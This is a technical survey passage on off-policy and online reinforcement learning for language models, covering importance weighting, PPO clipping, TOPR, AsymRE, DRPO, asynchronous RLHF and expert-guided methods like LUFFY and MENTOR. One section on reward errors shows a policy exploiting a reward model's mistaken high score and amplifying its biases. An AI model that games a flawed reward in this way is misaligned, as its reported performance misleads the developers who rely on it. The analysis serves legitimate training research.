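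The source of the answers made a much larger difference to supervised fine-tuning. EuroLLM-9B kept its average score when it trained on its own best answers but lost almost seven points when it trained on aya-3B's. The four-answer example suggests why. Training on the policy's own correct answers moves it towards 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B. The reverse KL from the starting policy is then 0.36, the lowest possible for a policy that gives only good answers. Copying a person who always writes B would also remove every bad answer, but the KL would be 2.30. If a larger move does more damage to other abilities in a shared network, a model should forget less when it learns from its own answers. Mode-seeking reduces variety because it strengthens good answers that the model already tends to give, and it could then help with retention for the same reason.

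However, aya-3B lost 7.4 points after supervised fine-tuning on its own answers, nearly as much as it lost after training on the existing dataset. DPO avoided serious losses with every source of answers, but its learning rate was one-fortieth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, which may account for much of the difference. DPO's loss also refers explicitly to the original model. Zhang and colleagues did find that DPO changed the models in useful ways. On open-ended prompts, one language-model judge preferred the tuned version of each model in all seven languages.

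### Generation time and reward errors

Generating answers often takes more time than computing the updates. In the experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, PPO took almost four times as long as offline DPO on Min Length and about sixty times as long on Skew Length. On-policy DPO was faster than offline DPO on Min Length, because it needed fewer updates, but slower on Skew Length. Zhang and colleagues generated about nine million answers for each model before training began. Tang and colleagues compared methods at a given KL divergence rather than a given computing time, so their results don't show that online training is better for a fixed amount of computation.

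Sampling also gives the policy more opportunities to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of 0, but mistakenly gives D a score of 1.2 because D was missing from its training data. DPO on stored pairs of A, B and C would never raise D's logit directly. Sampling from the current model produces D one time in twenty, and D's advantage is +0.44, compared with +0.24 for A. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would give only D.

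Tang and colleagues found that both online and offline policies improved as they moved away from the starting model and then got worse, as judged by a more reliable preference model. Online training peaked higher, so its greater exposure to reward errors did not cancel its advantage. Zhang and colleagues found online training less helpful on Danish tasks. DPO on answers sampled once from the starting model gained about 0.6 points, while a version that kept sampling new answers stayed within 0.2 points of where it began. They attribute this to the policy amplifying the reward model's biases. But the online version drew only 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and they describe the result as suggestive. One batch of the model's own answers may also be enough when the policy doesn't have to move far.

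Fresh samples help most when good answers are unlikely, but they stop helping if the model never produces a good answer. The tasks of Tajwar and colleagues avoid this problem because they reward partial progress. A 150-token answer scores better than a 200-token one, so the policy can approach very short answers gradually. In the ten-token problem, a single token near 70 earns part of the reward. If R1 required all ten tokens to be within five places of 70, the reference model would almost never earn the reward, since each token falls in that range only a few per cent of the time. Many verifiable rewards in mathematics are all-or-nothing, so when every answer fails, the policy can't learn which one came closest.

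## Learning from answers the current model did not produce

Large training runs are usually partly off-policy, even when developers intend to train a language model on its own fresh answers. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a strictly on-policy system has to finish generating and scoring each batch before it can update the policy. Scoring can take minutes or hours when it involves running code, browsing the web or asking a person. Developers therefore let some machines generate answers while others update the policy, so the answers often come from a version several updates old.

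Developers also often make several updates on one batch, and only the first can be on-policy. Even that update may not be exactly on-policy, because generation and training usually run on different software. The two programs round numbers differently, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* used separate libraries for generation and training. It also sampled only from the 500 most likely tokens at each position, so some answers the model could give never appeared in its training data.

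### Importance weights

Write π for the current policy and μ for the behaviour policy, the one that produced the answers. The policy gradient, Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y), is equal to an average over μ:

∇J = Σ μ(y) [π(y)/μ(y)] r(y) ∇ log π(y).

The ratio in brackets, called the importance weight, reduces the influence of answers that the current policy gives less often than the old one did and increases the influence of those it gives more often. If μ can produce every answer that π can, the average gradient equals the on-policy one.

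The cost is variance. The weights average 1 under μ, and their variance is

Σ π(y)²/μ(y) − 1.

Suppose the stored answers in the four-answer example come from the starting policy, and ten average REINFORCE steps have moved the current policy to about (0.88, 0.06, 0.05, 0.02). The weights are then about 1.47 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.40 for D, and their variance is only about 0.3.

The problem is much worse for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of its token weights. For a 1,000-token answer, the weight is about 21,000 if every token is 1% more likely than it was under the old policy, and about 0.00004 if every token is 1% less likely. Random differences also produce high variance. Suppose each token's weight is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, independently of the others. The answer's average weight is still 1, but the variance is about 21,000, and an answer with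 500 tokens of each weight has a weight of only 0.007. A few answers then dominate the batch, and most contribute almost nothing. Researchers call this exponential growth in variance the curse of horizon.

### What clipping does instead

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token separately. This keeps the weights moderate, but it ignores the possibility that the current policy would rarely have written the tokens that came before. With ρ for the token's weight and A for its advantage, the objective for one token is

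min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The table shows the effect when ε is 0.2.

| Token's advantage | Now over 20% more likely than when sampled | Now over 20% less likely than when sampled |
|---|---|---|
| positive | no gradient | gradient continues, with weight ρ |
| negative | gradient continues, with weight ρ | no gradient |

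If each answer in the example were a single token, PPO at the later policy would no longer learn from the stored copies of A, C or D, because their probabilities have already moved far enough in the intended direction. It would still learn from B, which is good but has become less likely. In the lower-left case, the weight has no upper limit, so a bad token that has become much more likely can still cause a very large update.

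This works well when developers replace the batch often. Otherwise, most tokens eventually leave the range and learning slows. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, PPO stopped improving when Llama 3 8B trained on a large fixed batch of its own answers. That is a harsher test than PPO's usual setting, in which it makes only a few updates per batch.

### Why stored bad answers are dangerous

A developer could also ignore the mismatch and apply REINFORCE directly to the stored answers. With a baseline V, and V_μ for the average reward under μ, one average step changes the logit of answer y by

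μ(y) [r(y) − V] − π(y) [V_μ − V].

With rewards of 1 and 0, V_μ is 0.70 in the example. Setting V to 0.5 is equivalent, apart from the step size, to using rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline. The first step then lowers C's logit by 0.175, as on-policy training would. As C becomes rare, the on-policy change shrinks toward zero, but the change from stored answers levels off at −0.125 per step. C eventually loses about 20% of its remaining probability at every step with stored answers.

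With independent logits, driving C's probability towards zero does no harm in itself. But A's logit eventually rises by 0.10 per step and B's by only 0.05, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by about 5% per step without limit. In a real network, the parameters that push C's logit towards minus infinity also affect other answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports that uncorrected REINFORCE improved Llama 3 at first, but that performance then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's answers lacked the phrase that was supposed to introduce the final result.

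### Penalties that fade

The paper's own method, TOPR, gives every good answer full weight and applies importance weights only to bad ones. It reduces a bad answer's weight once the current policy is less likely to produce it than the old policy was.

| Method | Weight on good answers | Weight on bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on good answers only | 1 | 0 |
| Uncorrected REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
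| Importance weighting | π/μ | π/μ |
| Truncated importance weighting | π/μ, at most 1 | π/μ, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | π/μ, at most 1 |

At the later policy in the example, TOPR gives B a weight of 1, compared with 0.60 under importance weighting, so a good answer that has become rare can recover. It gives C a weight of 0.20, close to the reduced pressure that on-policy sampling would apply. Once the bad answers are less likely than they were under μ, TOPR's objective is, up to a constant,

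0.60 log π(A) + 0.10 log π(B) − π(C) − π(D).

Its maximum is (0.86, 0.14, 0, 0), the same policy that training on good answers alone would reach. So with independent logits, the negative gradients remove bad answers faster but don't change the final policy or eliminate B. Any further benefit must come from shared parameters or stopping before the maximum.

The paper tested TOPR on GSM8K and MATH with rewards of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty. TOPR was more accurate than PPO, DPO and uncorrected REINFORCE on GSM8K, and nearly doubled the original model's accuracy on MATH. Training only on good answers led to substantially lower accuracy. Some of TOPR's gain came from formatting, since TOPR sharply reduced the share of answers without a readable result.

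Formatting does not explain all of it, though. The paper also trained Llama 3 8B to judge other solutions. The share of judgements that a program couldn't read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%, and the share that were correct rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. Among readable judgements, accuracy rose from about 50% to about 72%.

Under ordinary settings, truncation mattered less than the theory suggests. The gradients from full importance weighting grew steadily larger, but it performed as well as TOPR because the training code limited the size of each update. With a looser limit and the share of wrong answers raised to 60%, full importance weighting made the model worse than it was before training, while TOPR still improved it.

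TOPR worked best when only 10–20% of the effective weight was on good answers. Changing either the data or the baseline to reach that share had the same effect. With rewards of ±1 and equal numbers of good and bad answers, a baseline of 0.8 gives each good answer a weight of 0.2 and each bad one a weight of 1.8, so good answers make up 10% of the total weight. Based on this finding, the paper's training sets kept one correct answer per problem and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce.

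TOPR may lose some of this advantage on long answers, because its weight depends on the probability of the whole answer. The experiments limited answers to 512 tokens. At that length, if each token becomes 1% less likely, the weight falls to about 0.006. With reasoning many times longer, negative gradients could disappear almost as soon as the policy begins to change.

### Lowering the baseline

Arnal and colleagues use no importance weights at all. Their method, asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), subtracts a baseline that is slightly lower than the average reward:

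advantage = r − (V̂ + δV), with δV negative,

where V̂ is the average reward of the answers sampled for that prompt. Their reasoning is that a model has less to learn from another policy's mistakes than from its own, because it may be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

To see what the shift does, let δ = −δV, so that every advantage rises by δ. The average update becomes

Σ μ(y) [r(y) − V_μ] ∇ log π(y) + δ Σ μ(y) ∇ log π(y).

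The second sum is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on all the behaviour policy's answers, good and bad. It is zero when π = μ. Otherwise, raising every advantage by δ adds a forward KL penalty, δ KL(μ || π), which keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes the shift as imitation of an older policy.

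Later papers write the shift in different ways, so its sign needs checking in each one. Some subtract a positive constant from the baseline, which is equivalent to adding a negative δ as Arnal and colleagues do. Decugis and colleagues also add δ to the baseline, but they report the recommended value as +0.01 and describe the method as a bias towards negatives. Arnal and colleagues recommend about −0.1, which favours positives.

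Arnal and colleagues also worked out which policy training converges to if it continues indefinitely on the same stored answers with independent logits. The next table applies their theorem to the four-answer example when training starts from the behaviour policy.

| Baseline V | Final policy (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.71, 0.12, 0.15, 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.86, 0.14, 0, 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 |
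| 0.4 to 0.7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

With a very low baseline, training mostly copies the old policy, including its mistakes. With a baseline of 0, the model trains only on good answers. Raising the baseline further removes bad answers faster but eventually eliminates B as well. At or above V_μ, the final policy generally gives only one answer, and above V_μ that answer can be a bad one. For example, if V is 1 and the current policy already gives C more than about 92% of the time, penalising the stored copies of C and D leads the policy to give C every time, because the penalty on D raises C's probability by more than the penalty on C lowers it.

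In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the number that survived dropped suddenly to one when the baseline reached V_μ. Just below that point, many answers survived and the average reward was higher, but still below the best available. Repeated rounds of training with fresh data improved the policy only when the baseline was below V_μ. Baselines of 0.5 or lower gave a better final result than one just under V_μ, which was 0.54.

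Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, with rewards of ±1 and eight answers per prompt. In the main Llama runs, they replaced the behaviour policy every 250 steps. Training accuracy tended to improve as δV rose towards 0, but collapsed when δV was 0 or higher. All seven Llama runs with δV at 0 collapsed, while runs at −0.1 were more stable.

The recommended shift does more to keep training stable than to preserve variety. A δV of −0.1 corresponds to −0.05 when rewards are 1 and 0, which gives a baseline of 0.65 in the example. B would still disappear if training continued long enough on the same data. Replacing the data stops the policy from reaching that limit, but the next round then starts from a narrower policy.

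TOPR favors negative weight at levels where AsymRE collapses. A baseline of 0.8 on a balanced dataset, for example, corresponds to a δV of +0.8, well inside AsymRE's collapse range. The methods differ because TOPR's penalties fade as bad answers become rare, while AsymRE's stay at full strength until the developer replaces the data.

### Answers that are not in the data

The logit formula also shows what happens to an answer that the behaviour policy never gave. Its first term is zero, leaving a change of

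−π(y) [V_μ − V].

The quantity in brackets is the total positive weight in the data minus the total negative weight. If it is positive, training lowers the logits of unseen answers. If it is zero, training leaves them unchanged, and if it is negative, training raises them, most of all for answers that are already likely. This last case is the squeezing effect again, except that the policy may now move towards answers nobody has scored.

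*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same dividing line by comparing total negative and positive weight. No stable policy with finite logits exists when the negative weight is larger, and the logits generally drift without limit when the two are equal. The group mean used in GRPO makes the two weights exactly equal, which may explain why AsymRE runs with δV at 0 were so fragile.

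Even when positive weight dominates, a stable policy exists only if the positive and negative answers overlap enough. Suppose that at some position a token has 50% of the positive weight and 40% of the negative weight, and that total negative weight is half of total positive weight. Positive-only training would settle at a probability of 0.50 for this token. With the negatives included, it settles at

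(0.50 − 0.5 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60.

If negative weight rises to 90% of positive weight, the same calculation gives 1.40, which no policy can reach, so the logits never converge. An answer that appears only as a negative, like C, also rules out a stable finite policy. Huo and colleagues found that a moderate shift beyond the positive-only target can improve reward on held-out data, but stress that stability alone doesn't make a policy better.

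Their remedy, DRPO, measures how remote a stored answer is from the current policy by its negative log-probability, −log π(y). It applies the full penalty up to a threshold and reduces it exponentially beyond. For a language model, this is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by

[π(y)/π₀]^k whenever π(y) is below π₀,

where π₀ is the probability at the threshold and k sets the speed of the decline. With k = 1, the rule closely resembles TOPR's, with a fixed threshold in place of μ(y). The threshold makes a difference for answers that were unlikely from the start. If π₀ is 0.10, DRPO halves the first penalty on D, whose probability is 0.05, while TOPR applies it in full because π and μ are still equal. DRPO can therefore limit the squeezing effect from the first step.

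When a bad answer is penalized repeatedly, its probability falls exponentially without DRPO but only polynomially with it. With k = 1, the probability is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of steps. This slower decline disturbs the rest of the network less, but it takes longer to remove an answer that a developer never wants to see.

### A KL penalty in place of importance weights

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) studied off-policy updates that give each stored answer a single weight and subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt. They proved that only two kinds of these updates can leave the optimal policy unchanged once training has reached it. One uses importance weights for whole answers and therefore suffers from the curse of horizon. The other uses a KL penalty to the reference model with a suitable baseline, such as the group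 mean.

The KL version works because of an identity from the analysis of the target distribution. At the optimal policy π*,

r(y) − β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] = β log Z

for every answer. With β = 1 in the example, the left-hand side is 0.79 for A, B, C and D alike. Subtracting the average then leaves an advantage of zero for each answer, so the update vanishes whoever produced the data. Without the KL penalty, the bad answers in storage keep a negative advantage and their logits never stop falling.

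Away from the optimum, this update reduces the variance of the penalised reward among answers to the same prompt. At the first step from the reference model, the KL term is zero and the update is simply

Σ μ(y) [r(y) − V_μ] ∇ log π(y),

which is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* had argued in 2025 that methods like GRPO already have a valid off-policy interpretation, and Cao and colleagues say that their theory makes this observation precise. The interpretation depends on the KL term at later steps, however. A developer who drops the penalty and keeps reusing answers gets the update that collapsed in Arnal and colleagues' runs.

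The proof also assumes that the model's choice determines the next state. This is true when a model adds a token to its answer, but it may not be true for an agent whose next input depends on a changing website or another person.

Cao and colleagues found that AsymRE's shift also reduces how much the stored answers must cover. With the KL penalty and the plain group mean, their performance guarantee requires those answers to cover what every policy under consideration might do. Once δ is added to the advantages, the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Under certain conditions, the shifted update is equivalent to choosing the best policy under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism because the method does not assume that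 unseen answers are good.

The guarantee still has limited practical value for long answers. It measures coverage with the χ² divergence, which for complete texts is exactly the variance of the importance weight. In the earlier case with token weights of 1.1 and 0.9, this variance is about 21,000. So although the method avoids noisy weights during training, its guarantee is weak whenever those weights would be noisy. In the theory, δ also shrinks as the amount of data grows, whereas Arnal and colleagues recommend a constant.

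### Targets that temper high rewards

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, studied methods that use old answers without importance weights but penalise large changes in their log-probabilities. One example is OAPL, from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026). With π_old for the old policy, these methods maximise the average over its answers of

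A log π(y) − (β/2) [log (π(y)/π_old(y))]².

Let ρ be the final value of π/π_old. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

log ρ + τρ = A/β,

where τ is a constant for each prompt. If τ is 0, the answer's probability grows by a factor of exp(A/β), as in ordinary KL-penalised training. If τ is positive, large advantages have a much smaller effect. With τ = 1 and A/β = 10, ρ is about 8 instead of 22,000. Sakhi and colleagues call the resulting policy Lambert-tempered, after the mathematical function that solves the equation.

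The baseline determines τ. Averaging the equation over the old policy's answers gives

τ = average advantage / β + KL(π_old || π).

If the baseline is the mean reward, the average advantage is zero and τ is positive whenever the policy changes. The log-ratios implied by the advantages would make the probabilities add up to more than 1, so training can't match them exactly, and it reduces the largest increases most. OAPL's theoretical baseline makes τ exactly zero with unlimited samples. With a small group, an error in the baseline can make τ negative, and the policy then concentrates even faster than under the ordinary KL target. In practice, OAPL computes its baseline with a larger β than it uses for the penalty, which brings the baseline closer to the mean. Sakhi and colleagues argue that OAPL's stability comes from this adjustment, which the original theory doesn't explain.

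They propose adding β to the mean-centred advantage instead, which guarantees that τ is at least 1. This is a shift in the same direction as AsymRE's. In their experiments, the change made training less sensitive to β than it was with OAPL, more stable with older data and better at maintaining entropy.

Tempering can also preserve variety when two good answers have slightly different rewards. Suppose the rewards are 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C and D, and β is 0.02. The tempered target with the shifted advantage then gives A a probability of about 0.89 and B about 0.11, a ratio of roughly 8 to 1, compared with 890 to 1 under the ordinary KL target. It still removes nearly all bad answers. But the 8 to 1 ratio is the result of one round of training. When the developer replaces the old policy with the new one, the next round starts from that ratio and can widen the gap again.

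Arnal, Cao and Sakhi, with their respective colleagues, all conclude that training on old answers works better when the average advantage is shifted above zero, which keeps the policy from moving probability towards answers that the data barely cover. Arnal and colleagues want to reduce the influence of old failures, whereas Cao and colleagues want to avoid overestimating unseen answers, and Sakhi and colleagues want to avoid overcommitting to the few highest rewards in a batch. TOPR and DRPO achieve a similar result without a shift, because their penalties fade and positive weight eventually dominates.

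AsymRE, the simplest of these methods, had mixed results in an independent test. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO in off-policy training, using seven mathematics benchmarks. AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE scored 9 points higher on MATH500 and about 5 points higher on GSM8K, but lower on all three competition sets, including AIME 2025, where it scored 14.2% to GRPO's 18.5%. Greater caution may slow learning on hard problems, where correct answers are rare, but the competition sets are too small to establish this.

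## Combining fresh, stale and outside answers

Fresh answers take computing time to generate, and a developer has a limited amount of it. Stale answers save that time but make the updates biased or noisy. Answers from a stronger model or a person can contain solutions the current model would never find, but the model may learn little from text that is very unlike its own. Zhao and colleagues note that strong systems often combine several kinds of training. Outside answers introduce behaviour that the model can't yet produce reliably, and its own answers let training correct what it actually does.

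### Generating and training at the same time

Suppose a batch of answers takes time G to generate and time T to train on. A synchronous system alternates between the two, so each round takes G + T. An asynchronous system trains on one batch while other machines generate the next, so each round takes as long as the slower of the two. This can at most double the speed, and every batch is slightly out of date by the time the system trains on it.

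The slowest answer determines G in a synchronous system. If 127 answers take one minute and the last takes ten, training waits ten minutes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a common problem when training reasoning models, whose answers vary greatly in length. GRPO adds another delay because it can't compute an advantage until a whole group of answers is complete. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this worsens staleness in asynchronous training, since finished answers age while they wait for the rest of their group.

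Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Asynchronous RLHF* whether a delay of one update lowers quality. They used online DPO to train a chatbot and a small mathematics model, each with and without the delay. They sampled two answers per prompt for the chatbot and four for the mathematics model.

| Task | Measure | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
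| Chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B | win rate against human-written answers | 57.2% | 57.2% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Rho 1B | accuracy | 52.2% | 52.6% | 41% |

The delay did not measurably reduce quality in either case. Both versions of the chatbot run used the same fast generation software and the same division of GPUs, so the saving came from overlapping the two stages. In the smaller summarisation experiments, the synchronous runs used slower generation software, which exaggerates the benefit of asynchrony. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous systems would probably outperform their setup.

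When generation and training run at different speeds, some machines still sit idle. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried two ways of using the idle time. When generation was slower, they made up to three updates on each batch, which raised the win rate per generated answer for the two smaller models. When training was slower, they sampled four answers per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and worst, which reached about the same win rate as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast. With both methods, however, the policy drifted further from the starting model for the same win rate.

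*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) keeps training strictly on-policy even though generation and training run at the same time. The gradients in a batch can be added in any order, so the system can process early answers while it is still generating later ones, provided the policy stays fixed until the batch is complete. It still has to wait for the slowest answer before it can start the next batch.

### How often to refresh the answers

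To test delays longer than one update, Noukhovitch and colleagues generated N mini-batches at a time and made one update on each before generating more, with N between 1 and 64. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and measured its win rate, which is how often a larger "gold" reward model scored its summaries above human-written ones. With PPO, the win rate was about the same at N = 2 as at N = 1, then declined roughly with the logarithm of N. Stale data slowed PPO's progress, but for a given drift from the starting model, the win rate was the same at every N.

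PPO did best with fully fresh data, but online DPO degraded much less as the data aged and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. Sampling two answers and fine-tuning on the better one did not give the same tolerance of stale data, so DPO's tolerance probably comes from comparing good and bad answers, not from the extra sample. DPO also gives less weight to pairs that the policy has already learned from. Larger policies tolerated stale data better, but using a larger reward model did not improve tolerance.

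Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). They varied the number of updates between copies of the latest policy to the machines that generate answers. The table gives MATH500 accuracy after training on mathematics, and AlpacaEval win rates and Arena-Hard scores after training on ordinary chatbot requests. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard answers.

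| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

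In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On chatbot requests, a gap of 100 was too unstable to use. That dataset had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates covered all of them, and a gap of 100 would have meant about three passes with the same old policy. Even a gap of 10 may have hurt performance, since the Arena-Hard score was 7 points lower than with fully online training. With a second judge, an older version of GPT-4, the scores were almost the same.

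Lanchantin and colleagues say that the time saved depends on the implementation and grows with the gap between refreshes, because the system can generate all the answers for that gap in parallel. The evidence from mathematics suggests that most of the benefit of online training comes from refreshing the data occasionally, which fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' findings about DPO and larger policies. The number of updates is only a rough guide to staleness, which depends on how far the policy has moved. A policy trained at half the learning rate moves roughly half as far in the same number of steps.

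Refreshing less often did not preserve variety. Token entropy fell substantially on the mathematics task in both the online and semi-online runs, with DPO as well as GRPO. It fell less on chatbot requests, where rewards were graded instead of binary. Holding it steady with an entropy bonus was difficult.

Researchers have since reported success with much older data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained on answers up to 128 updates old. They found that instability follows a fall in the effective sample size, which measures how many answers in a batch really contribute once importance weights are applied:

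effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Eight answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 7 and the other seven have weights of 1/7, the effective size is only 1.3. The method lowers the learning rate when the effective size falls, which slows learning from a bad batch but makes training more stable. It also chooses the baseline that gives the least variance.

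*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* reports that its method, OAPL, which avoids importance weights, matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer generated samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a squared loss of the kind that Fawkes and Hartford later generalised, and reports training about five times as fast as the asynchronous DPO of Noukhovitch and colleagues. These comparisons come from the developers of each method. They show that stale data can work with a suitable loss, but not how the methods would rank on the same task and hardware.

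### Mixing the model's own answers with others'

Outside answers come from other models, whereas stale answers come from an earlier version of the same model. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied outside answers by running DPO on two 8-billion-parameter models and changing only the source of the preference pairs. The outside pairs came from existing datasets, which collect answers from many models. Each model's own pairs came from its starting version, so they were on-policy only for the first update. A reward model ranked the answers.

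The better source of training answers depended on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on its own answers gave a win rate 5.7 points higher than training on outside answers for mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher for coding prompts. The win rate was 2.9 points lower for creative writing and 3.3 points lower for personal recommendations. Answer length didn't explain the pattern.

One possible explanation is that a problem with a single correct answer requires the model to stop making its own mistakes, which appear in its own samples. An open-ended request has many good answers, but the model's own samples include few of them. Two samples from the four-answer policy include B only 19% of the time, whereas another model might give B often. The evidence for this division is only suggestive, because a language model judged even the mathematics and coding answers by comparing them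 with GPT-4 Turbo's, which doesn't directly measure correctness, and differences of about 3 points within one category of prompts are small.

Li and Khashabi then drew half the training data from each source, keeping the total number of pairs the same. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for two preference datasets.

| Source of the pairs | Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 |
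|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Other models | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| The model itself | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half from each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The mixture did best in all four cases and also beat HyPO, which uses the model's fresh answers only to estimate a KL penalty. The paper's headline gain of 6 points matches only the Tulu results; for Llama, the average gain over a single source was about 3 points. An equal split worked better than the other proportions tested.

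The mixture may help because outside answers are more varied, but variety alone was not enough. When Li and Khashabi made the model's own answers more varied, by raising the temperature or asking for different responses, both the quality of the answers and the trained model's win rate fell. Keeping only the outside pairs with the highest rewards improved the mixture further. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion in *CROCO* that the source of the answers matters and their quality does not. However, the outside answers in *CROCO* came from a smaller model, while UltraFeedback includes answers from GPT-4, so the two studies tested quite different kinds of outside data.

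### Expert solutions in reinforcement learning

Outside answers have a clearer purpose when the model fails every attempt at a problem, because it then learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) added one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 to seven answers from the model being trained. Its method, LUFFY, computes the advantages over all eight.

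If the model's seven answers are all wrong, the group's mean reward is 1/8. The method subtracts this mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the expert solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. If six of the seven are right, the expert's advantage is only +0.125, and if all seven are right, it is zero. The model therefore imitates the expert mainly on problems it can't yet solve.

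The expert solution also needs an importance weight. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability for each token to 1, as if the expert would always write that solution. This lets them use existing solutions without computing the expert's probabilities, even if the two models divide text into tokens differently. But the weight then equals the policy's own probability for the token, so an expert token with a probability of 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence it would have in supervised fine-tuning. The policy quickly reinforced expert tokens that already had a high probability but learned little from unlikely ones, and its entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary GRPO.

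To correct this, LUFFY replaces the weight π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1). Differentiating gives a gradient weight of

0.1π / (π + 0.1)².

The table compares the weights before multiplying by the advantage.

| Probability of the expert's token | Supervised fine-tuning | Without the correction | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
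| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

LUFFY learns most from tokens to which the policy assigns a probability near 0.1, which are unlikely but plausible. It still learns very little from tokens with a probability close to zero.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 mathematics problems and report average gains over earlier reinforcement learning methods of 6.4 points on six mathematics benchmarks and 6.2 points on tests outside mathematics. LUFFY also trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems that were too hard for reinforcement learning from the model's own answers. This is stronger evidence that the expert solutions taught the model something it couldn't find unaided.

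A later comparison found much smaller gains from LUFFY. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with a strengthened version of GRPO on the average of nine benchmarks. The two tied at 42.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and nearly tied on a 3-billion-parameter model. On Llama 3.1 8B, LUFFY led by 0.9 points. This comparison used different models and training problems from those of Yan and colleagues, and the Qwen models may have been able to solve most of its training problems without an expert.

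### Whole solutions or hints

Jiang and colleagues argue that imitating whole solutions restricts variety. A policy that always succeeds has an entropy of at most log K, where K is the number of correct solutions it can find, and copying one fixed solution adds little to K. Many words in a solution also reflect the expert's style rather than the reasoning. In their tests, LUFFY's models used words such as "okay" and "wait" far more often than models trained on their own answers.

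Their alternative, MENTOR, asks the expert for help only where the model is uncertain. At each token it samples from a mixture,

(1 − w) × policy + w × expert,

where w rises with the policy's entropy at that point, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the four answers are single tokens, the expert's probabilities are (0.30, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05) and w is 0.5. The mixture is then (0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05), so B becomes much more likely without displacing A. When the policy is confident, w is close to zero and it continues in its own words.

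MENTOR also uses these guided answers only as positive examples. A guided answer gets a positive advantage if its reward exceeds the average reward of the model's own answers and zero otherwise, so MENTOR never penalises the model for failures that the expert may have caused. It reduces the expert's influence as training continues.

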